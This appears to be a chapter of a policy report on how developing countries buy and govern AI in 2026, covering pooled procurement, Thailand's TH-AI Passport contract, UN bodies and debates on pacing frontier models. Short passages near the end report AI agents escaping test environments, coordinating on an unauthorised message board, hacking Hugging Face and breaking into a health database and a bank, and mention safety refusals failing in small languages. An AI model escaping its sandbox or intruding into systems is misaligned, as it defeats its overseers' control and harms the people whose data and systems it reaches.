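How much the gap matters depends on the task. A larger model would add little to an app that already recognises cassava disease more accurately than a trained adviser. It could greatly help a doctor with a puzzling patient or an official drafting a trade agreement, and a poor country has fewer specialists for them to consult. Governments would be wrong to treat small AI as a reason not to buy access to the best models for the few thousand people who could use them well. Access for 5,000 doctors and officials would cost $500,000 a year, slightly less than Latam-GPT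 cost, if each used 10 million tokens a year at $10 per million.

The World Bank recommends matching the model to the risk, with a much higher standard for disease screening than for everyday tasks. It also calls "good enough" a minimum to build on. For a clinic, that means planning for when the small tool fails. If the app rejects a photograph, the nurse needs a stronger model or a specialist to send it to, so the budget has to cover that backup as well as the app.

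## Can developing countries get better terms from AI suppliers?

Even a government that relies on small, cheap models has to buy something from abroad, such as chips, cloud services or access to a stronger model for difficult cases. Erin Black argued in Bangkok that countries are in a weak position in these deals when each takes its own approach. According to The American Bazaar, she wanted common negotiating principles, as well as permanent regional forums and shared research facilities. She thought a region with its own data and evaluations could influence technical standards instead of reacting to them.

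Ansu Sooful warned that cheap services from the largest cloud companies could be a "poison chalice". A group of countries could negotiate an excellent price and still get a bad deal if the contract let the supplier keep the data or made it hard to leave. Sooful expected the African Union's policy frameworks to strengthen the continent's position as more business leaders saw the risk.

### What a group can do that one country can't

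The simplest advantage of buying as a group is volume. A supplier has to negotiate a contract, test its model in a new language and train support staff whether the customer has 10,000 users or ten million. A joint contract spreads the cost of this work over more users, so the supplier can charge less per person and still earn more in total.

Common standards would also help by letting smaller firms bid. If ten ministries ask for ten different data formats and security certificates, only a very large company can satisfy them all. Shared tests, which Black's research facilities could write, would show whether a cheaper model is good enough in the region's languages.

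A group also needs an alternative if the talks fail. If the countries could host an open-weight model of similar quality for $6 a year per user, a company asking for $10 will struggle to get much more than $6. Pooling demand makes the threat to host a model more believable. For example, if hosting saves money only above roughly 380,000 questions a day, few small countries can credibly threaten to do it alone, but ten countries with 50,000 questions a day each would pass that level together.

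But governments seldom want the same thing. Each would like to host the shared data centre, and a supplier can split the group by offering one member a free pilot project. They also disagree about rules. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reported that Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, argued at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that governance shouldn't start with regulation. A government that agrees with him has little reason to accept strict common terms on data.

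Differences in size also make it harder for countries to buy as a group. India can bargain alone and would gain little from joining Antigua and Barbuda, but a group without India loses most of its purchasing volume. A group that needs approval from every member's cabinet may also take two years to choose a model, and the developer will have replaced it by then.

### How the Eastern Caribbean buys medicines

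Antigua and Barbuda already belongs to an effective buying group for medicines. It and its neighbours set up a joint service in 1986, which the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States now runs for nine countries and territories with a combined population of less than a million. The service adds up their orders, invites approved manufacturers to bid and awards each contract for the whole group. Members agree to buy the chosen medicines only through the service, so a losing manufacturer can't make separate deals with their ministries afterwards. Members also keep money in accounts at their shared central bank, which pays suppliers promptly in foreign currency.

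A survey of 20 common medicines in 2001–02 found that the group's prices were 44% lower than what its members could get individually. The figure is old, and the group probably got part of the discount for paying reliably rather than for buying in volume. That would help small countries that want to buy AI together, since they can promise to pay on time more easily than they can find more users.

These medicines mostly had several makers, however. *Pooled Procurement of Drugs in Low and Middle Income Countries* (2021), Dubois, Lefouili and Straub's study of drug purchases in seven countries, found that central purchasing lowered prices considerably, but less where a few manufacturers dominated the market.

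Covid-19 vaccines were an extreme case, because for a time manufacturers could not make enough of them. COVAX, the international scheme to buy and share them, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but reached its first billion only in January 2022. Rich countries had signed their own contracts early, and India restricted exports from a factory on which COVAX depended. Joint purchasing gave members little protection against richer buyers or export restrictions.

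Many companies can host an open-weight AI model, store records or run training courses, so a group of small countries could reasonably hope for savings on these services. The newest chips and the best closed models are more like vaccines in 2021, because few companies make them and demand is high. The US government also showed in June 2026 that it can stop foreigners from using a model they have paid for.

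### Offers from Washington, Beijing and the companies

The US government promotes complete AI systems. Under an executive order that President Donald Trump signed in July 2025, groups of American companies propose packages that combine chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. Each group has to explain who would build, own and operate the data centres, so one buyer might own its machines while another only rents them.

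China offers training and infrastructure alongside its companies' open-weight models. In July 2025 it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. According to Chen, Beijing used the 2026 Shanghai conference to promote such a package to the Global South and to seek more influence over global AI governance. Chen's report gave no prices or ownership terms. A downloaded model has the clearest terms of these offers, because a country that runs it on its own machines sends the developer no data. A data centre built on Chinese credit would come with a loan to repay and probably a maintenance contract.

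Companies also market directly to the public. OpenAI gave Indians who signed up from November 2025 a free year of ChatGPT Go, a cheap paid plan, and Google offered customers of the Indian phone company Jio 18 free months of a paid Gemini plan. These promotions come close to Sooful's poison chalice, since people form habits before the first bill arrives. A student can cancel after the free year and lose little, but a ministry that had moved its records and procedures onto a free service would find it much harder to leave.

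| Offer | Price | Main condition | Who holds the data | Who holds the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American export package | Negotiated, sometimes with government finance | American export rules | Depends on the contract | Depends on the companies' proposal |
| Chinese open-weight model | Usually free to download | The model's licence | The user, if it runs the model locally | The user or a cloud company |
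| Free year of a chatbot | Nothing at first, then a monthly fee | Signing up during the promotion | The company | The company |

### Thailand buys AI for five million people

Thailand tried to get a better price by buying in bulk on its own. Its TH-AI Passport scheme offers people aged 15 and over a year's access to paid-tier AI models through a platform called AiPASS. The contract, signed two months after the summit, was worth 1,621 million baht (about $45 million at The Nation's exchange rate) and covered five million people. That comes to about 324 baht ($9) per person for the year, or 27 baht a month.

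The seller is TH Consortium, a joint venture between Turnkey Communication Services and Human Intelligent, an e-learning company that is 49% Hong Kong-owned. The platform offers more than 30 models from 14 developers. Spring News' *TH-AI Passport ลงทะเบียนล่วงหน้าวันนี้ รัฐจ่ายตามการใช้งานจริง* (2026) listed GPT 5.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Pathumma, a Thai model. Users can also take courses developed with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

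Officials compared the 27 baht with the $19 to $20 a month that individuals pay for one such service, which would be a discount of about 96%. The real discount is probably smaller, because people who pay $20 tend to use AI a lot, while many of the five million would try it only occasionally. At $10 per million tokens, 27 baht buys 75,000 tokens, enough for about 75 short questions and answers a month. The comparison means little unless the Thai users can do as much as a paying subscriber.

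The tender was also poorly designed for getting a low price. The agency in charge, the Office of the National Digital Economy and Society Commission (ONDE), gave technical quality 80% of the marks and price only 20%. Three companies bid, and the winner's price was 1.5% below the official reference price. The ministry put the saving at 29 million baht, but the reference price that The Nation reported implies about 25 million. Five million users is far more than most developing countries could offer a supplier, but the bidders had little reason to compete for them on price.

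### What the critics said

The opposition People's Party attacked the tender first. One of its MPs, Pawoot Pongvitayapanu, said ONDE had announced the project and opened it for bids within 34 days, when projects of this size normally take three to six months. He also saw signs that someone had tailored the specifications. Another MP, Rukchanok Srinok, said an insider had sent her evidence that the company started work in October 2025, before the terms of reference were complete (RYT9, *"รักชนก" เปิดหลักฐานใหม่ แฉ TH-AI Passport ส่อทุจริตชัด*, 2026). These are allegations from political opponents. Chaichanok Chidchob, the digital minister, denied interfering in the tender, and his ministry said it needed a contractor with experience of very large state projects.

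A broader criticism was that Thailand was renting tools instead of building something itself. Spring News' *‘ครม.เงา’ จี้รัฐบาลยกเลิก TH-AI passport* (2026) reported that the opposition's shadow cabinet wanted to cancel the scheme and spend the money on local industry. The Standard's *The AI Pass* (2026) asked whether the state was building lasting abilities or just making a large purchase.

The contract was worth about 80 times what Latam-GPT cost and considerably more than India's expected grant to Sarvam, so the money could have funded substantial work on a national model. But Latam-GPT's weak results show that a national model can also disappoint, and a Thai shopkeeper would not have had one to use in 2026. The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly, since only 10.7% of Thais used AI in 2025, compared with 16.3% of people worldwide, according to figures in The Nation. Officials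 hoped the scheme would raise the Thai figure to about 23%, which assumes that nearly everyone who joined would be new to AI.

Karndee Leopairote, a politician who wanted the TH-AI Passport project to end, predicted that it would miss its target, according to Prachatai's *'การดี' ย้ำโครงการ TH-AI Passport* (2026). Her prediction had good support from an earlier trial of Google's Gemini, which was free for a month and open to any number of people but attracted fewer than 300,000.

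### Paying only for people who use it

Thailand got better contract terms than those in its tender because of criticism. In June, after weeks of pressure and a public forum, the committee overseeing the contract agreed to pay only for actual use of the better models, according to The Nation's *TH-AI Passport shifts to pay-per-use model to ease budget concerns* (2026). The committee also allowed the state to take places from people who skip the training and give them to others. The attorney general's office reviewed the new contract.

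Under its terms, the state pays 24.6951 baht a month for each active user. If all five million were active for a year, the bill would be about 1,482 million baht, so the original price probably also covered some fixed costs. The state pays only for "Innovators", who can use the Pro-level models. People who join in the first three months get this level free for 30 days, then must earn 100 points a month from training to keep it. Those who register after 30 November 2026 start as "Beginners" and must earn the points before becoming Innovators, according to Bangkokbiznews' *แกะสูตร Pay Per Use* (2026).

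A weakness of the new terms is that an Innovator counts as active after using the service once in a month. The consortium therefore earns the same from someone who asks for one recipe as from someone who works with AI every day, so it has a reason to attract many light users but little reason to help them do more with AI.

### The first weeks

Registration started well and then slowed. About 307,000 people had signed up by early afternoon on the first day, 19 August, and 1.13 million two days later. The total was about 1.3 million when the platform opened on 31 August and 1.52 million on 11 September, less than a third of the target.

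By then users had sent 8.7 million prompts and earned 139,519 course certificates, ONDE's secretary-general told reporters (PostToday, *BDE แจง TH-AI Passport*, 2026). That is fewer than six prompts per registered person in the first 12 days. The number of certificates is more encouraging for such a short period, since free courses often lose most of their students.

Bangkokbiznews' *ไม่มีเน็ตทำยอดไม่วิ่ง?* (2026) also reported more than 500,000 "concurrent" users. That many people can't have been active at once, because the platform received only about 500 prompts a minute on average. The figure more likely counts everyone who used it over a longer period.

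If 500,000 people counted as active, the state would owe about 12 million baht ($340,000) for a month. At the early rate, users would send about 22 million prompts that month. If each prompt took 1,000 tokens at $10 per million, the total would be $220,000, leaving $120,000 for the platform, the courses and the consortium's profit. That doesn't look excessive. But if all 1.52 million registered people sent at least one prompt as Innovators, the state would owe three times as much for the same amount of computing.

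Mobile data was another obstacle. After Chaichanok asked for help, the phone company AIS offered unlimited data inside the AiPASS app for 29 baht a month, which is more than the state pays per user for the AI.

Some early users complained that the models were worse than the ordinary paid versions and handled Thai unreliably. Chaichanok answered the first complaint by asking, "Have you tried it yourself?", according to Thairath's *Chaiyachonok Confirms TH-AI Passport Budget Based on Actual Usage* (2026). He answered the second by saying that development had to continue. A blind comparison with the paid versions on a few hundred Thai tasks would have answered both complaints better. No later usage totals seem to be public, so it is unclear how many people stayed after their 30 free days.

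### Where Thai users' questions go

The digital ministry says it stores and processes users' personal details, course records and behavioural data within Thailand. The platform detects and masks personal or sensitive information in each prompt, then sends the prompt to an AI provider in Thailand or abroad. The contract forbids providers from keeping prompts after answering them or using them to train models.

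Masking a name may not hide who the person is if, for example, someone writes that the head of a small district office takes bribes. By Mikael Loefstrand's tests, the ban on keeping prompts is only a promise unless Thai auditors can check the providers' systems, some of which are in other countries. The ban is still better than the usual terms of many free chatbots, which let the company train on conversations unless users object.

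The Thai state may gain more from the data than any foreign company. Users have to verify their identity with a government app, and the government wants to use aggregated data to develop a Thai "Sovereign AI Model". That could make AI work better in Thai, but a state-run scheme is also collecting information about what identified citizens do with AI. Users would need to know how the platform separates their names from their questions, and whether police or other officials can ask for either.

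### After the free year

Chaichanok said users would have to buy AI themselves after one year, according to Thairath's *Chaiyachonok” Delighted as TH AI Passport Registrations Hit 300,000* (2026). A single subscription normally costs 700 to 1,000 baht a month, at least 26 times the state's price. This arrangement resembles Sooful's poison chalice, except that the government pays for the trial and the AI companies may gain the customers. People who learned which tasks justify the cost would still benefit, and those who didn't could return to free versions.

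The ministry had asked for another 900 million baht for a second phase in the 2027 budget year, but on launch day Chaichanok said he would decide whether to continue after seeing if the scheme had improved people's lives. Renewal would be Thailand's best chance to bargain. The government will have a year of usage records, and because the platform offers models from many developers, it can drop an expensive one without sending users elsewhere. It could also give price more weight when judging bids, pay partly by usage and require bidders to pass a test in Thai.

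Thailand is also seeking other suppliers. In a July video for a summit run by the Chinese company Huawei, Chaichanok invited technology companies from around the world to build and test AI in Thailand. Xinhua's *Thailand urges global tech partners to help build "trusted AI" hub* (2026) mentions no deal or price.

### Regional machines and rules

African Union governments endorsed a continental AI strategy in 2024, but it doesn't require them to buy anything together. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments backed a declaration that proposed a $60 billion AI fund, which would depend on contributions. The same year, Cassava Technologies, an African technology company, announced a data centre with Nvidia chips in South Africa, with others to follow in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Developers across the continent could rent these machines, but Cassava would own them and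 set the price.

Large groups of countries can be too slow to negotiate a useful AI contract. The African Union adopted a binding convention on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014, but it came into force only in 2023, after 15 of the union's 55 members had ratified it.

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, has drawn up an AI policy roadmap for the Caribbean. The roadmap advises governments but doesn't provide shared machines or a joint budget. But the Eastern Caribbean has more experience with joint institutions than most regions. Besides the medicines service, it has a telecommunications authority that five of its states have shared since 2000. Adding AI services to an existing purchasing body would be easier than creating a new one, although a medicines buyer would need to hire people who can test software.

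South-East Asia has the most resources that people can already use. Anyone can download Singapore's SEA-LION models for the region's languages, largely because Singapore, a rich country, paid for them. The regional association, ASEAN, published a voluntary guide to AI governance in 2024, but it doesn't commit members to common contract terms. Thailand bought its five million places alone, and its neighbours gained no right to the same price.

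Other governments can now cite the price Thailand pays, which is less than 25 baht a month. A supplier that charges Laos or Cambodia five times as much for a similar service will have to explain the difference. Sharing prices and contract terms would give these governments some of the benefit of pooling without needing a joint budget or a site for a data centre, as long as none of them signs a contract that keeps the price secret.

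## What did governments agree on access to AI in 2026?

Two weeks after the Bangkok summit, governments took up many of the same questions at India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the first in a series of global AI summits to be held in the Global South, after those in Britain, South Korea and France. In New Delhi, unlike in Bangkok, governments endorsed the final text.

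### The New Delhi declaration

In the declaration's main passage on access (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026), the endorsing governments recognise the importance of making AI resources more affordable and easier to obtain, so that all countries can develop, adopt and deploy AI. They then "take note" of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which they describe as voluntary and non-binding. Diplomats use "take note" to acknowledge a document without approving it, so a government could endorse the declaration without taking a position on the charter.

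Critics found the declaration too generic, and its wording mostly supports them. It uses "voluntary" ten times and "take note" six times. It specifies no funding or deadlines and requires nothing of anyone in particular, so a company could double its prices for African customers without breaching it. The closest it comes to a promise is that the signatories "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations".

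The declaration's vague wording brought in almost every country with computing power to share. The United States and China both endorsed it, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. The previous summit, in Paris, had failed to reach consensus, and even in New Delhi the US delegation warned against centralised global control of AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit:88 Countries Endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). The United States would probably not have endorsed a declaration that set prices or quotas. But enemies can agree on a text like this because it requires nothing of them, so their signatures are little evidence of whether they would pay for anyone's access.

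Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed* describes a more specific side agreement, in which organisations and governments committed to develop data and tests for "under-represented languages and cultural contexts". Languages like Meitei lack these. But the participants kept their "flexibility" over tools and methods, so it would be hard to show that any of them had failed to deliver.

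### Who endorsed it

Reports give between 86 and 91 endorsers because the counts were made on different days and some included international organisations. On 21 February, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 88 endorsers, made up of 86 countries and two organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, and three days later IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported the new total of 91. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's copy, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. The ministry's own list has since reached 92 with the addition of Colombia, and includes 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

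Neither Thailand, where AIFOD had just met, nor Antigua and Barbuda, AIFOD's closest government partner, endorsed the declaration. Pakistan, Nigeria, South Africa and Barbados, which all spoke about AI at the UN later in the year, didn't endorse it either. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries did, although the declaration is about sharing AI's benefits with all of humanity. Some of the missing countries may not have sent anyone with authority to sign, so their absence doesn't prove that they objected.

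### What the UN's scientific panel can do

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI began work between the Bangkok and New Delhi summits. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that its 40 experts started a three-year term on 12 February 2026. The Secretary-General proposed the members and the General Assembly appointed them, with the United States voting against. They serve as individuals and don't take instructions from their governments.

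The panel reviews existing research and reports its findings, much as the UN's climate panel does. It can't make rules or tell governments which policies to choose. In its preliminary report, presented on 6 July, the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI systems can do, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

One of the panel's short briefs, from 22 November, covers AI capacity in poorer countries. It recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages to find out where the systems fall short or are unsafe, according to allAfrica (2026), which republished the UN's news report. The recommendation adds a safety concern to the argument Haobam Joyremba made in Bangkok, where he presented poor coverage of small languages mainly as a problem of exclusion. A model that refuses to explain in English how to make a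 poison may do so in a Caribbean creole, and only someone who speaks the creole is likely to notice.

### A dialogue that can't decide anything

In 2025, the General Assembly created a second body by consensus, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It is an annual meeting open to every government, as well as to companies, researchers and campaigners. According to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, its purpose is to discuss international cooperation and share lessons. Participants cannot adopt binding rules or spend money. The proposed themes for the first session included computing skills in developing countries and open AI models. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* noted that the UN ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired it.

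The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people came, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, gives over 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. The higher figure may include people who registered but followed online or did not take part. Press reports had wrongly suggested that Bangkok drew this kind of attendance, with governments sending people to speak for them.

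António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. That can't be literally true. It would leave only 52 countries with earlier experience, but about 90 had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and most of those must also have been in Geneva. He probably meant discussions in the smaller groups, such as the G7, that have written most AI principles so far. That claim is plausible and is a good argument for having the Dialogue.

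The session's main product is a summary by the two chairs. Governments did not negotiate its wording, so it commits none of them. The chairs found four areas of "emerging convergence". The first, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, is that AI could benefit people and societies if countries build capacity as well as access. The second is that gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.

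A government that wants access to AI would ask for different things than one that wants the capacity to evaluate and adapt it. Thailand bought access when it paid for five million chatbot accounts. Capacity would mean having a Thai team that can test those chatbots, adapt an open model, or tell the minister if the contract is bad. Access is much easier to give away, because the donor keeps the technology and gains users.

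Governments were further apart on human rights. A post on EJIL: Talk! by three legal scholars found no reference to human rights in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law. The post concluded that universal access to AI was the one recurring theme that could produce commitments. That may be right, but it is easier for governments to support access than to pay for it.

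Another difficulty is the number of meetings. *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (Narayanan and Danish, 2026), a brief for the South Centre, a think tank set up by developing countries, called for more coherence between the different processes and a fair place in them for the Global South. The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and Switzerland will host the next big AI summit seven weeks later. Japan also wants to host a summit, and Britain plans to make AI central to its presidency of the G20 group of large economies. A foreign ministry with one official for all technology questions can't prepare well for all of these. If the bargaining moves from one meeting to another, countries with large delegations will follow it more easily.

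### Three billion dollars

The main UN proposal to pay for AI capacity is a Global Fund for AI. An expert group advising Guterres recommended such a fund in September 2024 "to put a floor under the AI divide". Guterres worked out the details in a report to the General Assembly, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (UN, 2025).

The report sorts countries into five tiers. Countries in tier 0 have few experts, little computing power and unreliable electricity, and most have no national AI strategy. Those in tier 4 train their own large models. The fund would mainly help tier 0 countries reach tier 1, where countries have basic computing power in universities or government, some trained people and a few pilot projects. Guterres estimated that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could do this for a group of countries in two to four years. He did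 not say how many countries the group would include.

In New Delhi, Guterres asked for the top of that range. "Our target is $3 billion," he told the summit, which he said was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). That is true of only the very largest companies, and the sum is still small for the task. The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed countries, landlocked or small islands. Split evenly, $3 billion would give each about $33 million, less than Thailand's $45 million contract for one year of chatbots. At the lower figure of $1 billion, each would get about $11 million. That could still pay for a modest computing centre and a few dozen salaries, a large change for a country that has neither.

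All contributions would be voluntary. Guterres asked governments and foundations to contribute, and suggested that big technology platforms could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. To raise $3 billion, the platforms would need $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower one. He cited a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. That is roughly $130 million a year, and at that pace the AI fund would take 23 years to fill. Governments such as France also require passengers to pay the airline charge, whereas a technology company could stop donating whenever its profits fell.

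He also suggested borrowing. Donor governments would make legally binding pledges over 10 to 20 years, and investors would buy bonds and be repaid as the donors paid. The vaccine alliance Gavi has raised money this way. The report recommends it particularly for data centres, which is an odd fit because donors could still be paying for chips long after the chips were worth replacing. Borrowing would suit buildings, power supplies and training better.

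Nobody seems to have announced a pledge to the Global Fund. In 2025 Guterres said he would "soon begin consultations" on it, in a speech published by the UN. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). On 23 November, five weeks before he was due to leave office, the fund was still a proposal. The UN's separate Digital Cooperation Fund supports AI governance work, including the panel and the Dialogue. The voluntary contributions it seeks for those two bodies pay for meetings and research, not for computers in countries such as Malawi.

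Governments have offered more help in kind. By July, over 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN network for sharing expertise on building AI capacity. A centre in Beijing or Nairobi could train officials from other countries without waiting for a fund. The benefit will depend on how many officials it trains and who pays for their travel.

### What leaders asked for in September

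Leaders mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collected the positions of governments outside the West and China. Those governments disagreed with one another far more than the speakers in Bangkok had.

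| Country | What its representative asked for or defended |
|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, training and affordable access |
| DR Congo | A fund for AI capacity, with AI infrastructure linked to minerals such as cobalt |
| South Korea | A global AI hub, so that no country misses the basic benefits |
| India | Each nation's right to develop its own models |
| Barbados | Rules that every state has had a chance to shape |
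| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI |
| Argentina | No regulation in advance, and limited liability for companies that use AI agents |
| Nigeria | Using AI for health, schools and farming without giving in to "paranoia" |
| Pakistan | Care in pacing the most advanced AI, without "gatekeeping" |

These requests don't form a common position. The kind of convention Türkiye wants would restrict what Argentina wants to leave free, and India's right to develop its own models could conflict with international limits on the most capable ones. Bangladesh and DR Congo asked for things that others would have to provide. Both also said, in almost the same words, that the digital divide must not become an AI or "intelligence" divide, a line AIFOD's audience would have recognised.

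Some governments were more worried about control. On 21 September, Finland and Norway published a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, meaning the most advanced models at a given time. They asked for tests before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and proposed exploring a new international institution. Twenty-two leaders supported the call at its launch. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it, according to Global Issues.

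Two days after the launch, France chaired a meeting of the UN Security Council, the council's first devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The UN's scientific panel had just described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Guterres warned competing countries and companies against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

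The American representative, Michael Kratsios, accepted dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". Most of the companies whose models the other governments wanted to limit are American. As long as the United States holds that position, a UN rule could restrain those companies only if they chose to follow it or other countries made it a condition of doing business with them.

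### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN held a meeting in Bridgetown on 23 November that covered both AI safety and access to AI. More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and campaign groups took part, according to a Chinese-language report by Xinhua. The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome. Military uses of AI were not on the agenda, although Guterres repeated there that he wanted a ban on autonomous weapons.

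Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't carry these out alone. He wanted member states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries could use it to build up their own safety institutions, which is much less than the control over frontier models that Finland and Norway had in mind.

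A new Secretary-General will be in office for most of the year, since Guterres leaves at the end of December 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of his successor as critical for this reason. The new Secretary-General could drop the framework and the Global Fund without breaking any agreement, because governments have not yet agreed to either.

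The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. This could suit small states, where buying chips may be wasteful. A university in Barbados, for example, might need 500 chips for two weeks to adapt a model and hardly any for the rest of the year. The proposal has no budget yet, and members would have to settle who hosts the machines and whose work comes first.

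Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, went further than the text. When an interviewer raised the case of an AI agent breaking into a Barbadian bank, she agreed that the company behind the agent should pay for the damage, and that Barbados needed a "kill switch" to block that company's models in an emergency. She said that being able to stop a product "has to be a condition of the sale".

Mottley wants the buyer of an AI model, as well as the seller, to be able to switch it off. Governments were alarmed by the seller's switch in June, when Washington's order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone. A buyer's switch would work for a model that a ministry rents, provided the ministry has something to fall back on. It would not stop an agent that attacks a bank from abroad, or a criminal who runs a downloaded model on a laptop. Liability might help more against the foreign agent,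 but Barbados would have to trace the agent to a company and then make a foreign company pay.

President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they get access to markets. By then 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Companies would take a threat of exclusion from the European Union seriously, but Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, could make one only together with other countries.

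### Does slowing AI down protect poorer countries or hold them back?

In September, Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, said that his government took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, but that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He feared that a few countries or companies would use safety as a reason to control access to the technology.

Poorer countries have good reasons to want limits. They are the least able to deal with an accident or attack. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six between them, according to World Bank figures that Gill cited, so at least 19 of the roughly 25 low-income countries have none. If an AI agent gets into a hospital system in one of those countries, the hospital may have nobody to call. Such a country also can't test a new model before its citizens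 start using it. Testing by others, under common rules, would protect it at little cost, just as many small countries rely on larger ones' safety checks when they buy aircraft.

Opponents argue that limits on AI could make the present ranking of countries permanent. Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, five states could keep their bombs for the time being and everyone else was asked not to build any. Pakistan and India never joined, and both now have nuclear weapons. Their ministers unsurprisingly listen carefully when someone proposes to restrict a technology that others already have. Kashim Shettima, Nigeria's vice-president, was blunter than Dar, telling the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia."

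How a limit on AI affects countries that are behind depends largely on what it restricts. Suppose the leading developers are two years ahead of a team in Lagos. If they stop training larger models for a year while the team continues, the gap falls to one year, which helps the countries behind. If a rule instead allows only approved developers to go beyond a certain level, the leaders keep the models they already have above that level, and the team in Lagos cannot go past it. If the rule restricts who may use the best models, the team loses a tool that its competitors still have.

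Even a neutral rule can favour the leaders through its cost. If safety tests hypothetically cost $5 million per model, a company that spends $1 billion on training would hardly notice, but the same bill would be nine times Latam-GPT's whole budget. Applying the tests only to the most capable models would avoid this problem. The Finnish and Norwegian call is about these frontier models, which nobody in Lagos or Santiago is close to training.

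Dar's worry is a strong reason to care about who writes the rules, but it does little to show that pacing itself is wrong. The fairest form of pacing would slow the leading companies, leave smaller models alone, and let researchers from developing countries take part in the testing. The risk framework that Guterres wants includes support for countries to carry out evaluations. If that support goes unfunded, as the Global Fund has so far, only the countries that own the models would be able to evaluate them.

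Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but that it needed to spread faster in the Global South. Microsoft would profit from that spread. Safety and faster adoption are still compatible, because a clinic in Ghana can adopt last year's well-tested model while developers slow work on next year's.

### When companies hold back their models

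CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) reported that AI companies were already calling for slower development in September, while President Trump played down the risks. On 30 November, a week after Bridgetown, the chief executive of one of these companies, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

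These two decisions affect poorer countries differently. The six-week delay in training slows Anthropic and takes nothing away from anyone else, but it is far too short for a country without data centres to catch up. When Anthropic holds back a finished model, its own staff can use it but outsiders can't. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. After that, its researchers could be working with a system that developers in Nairobi can't rent.

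Most public services lose little for now, because existing models remain on sale. The danger comes later, if companies use unreleased models to build the next ones and their lead grows in ways outsiders can't measure. Axios reported in November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did so, the gap between the best AI in existence and the best AI a Kenyan company can buy would become much wider, even if that company had the same access as American customers.

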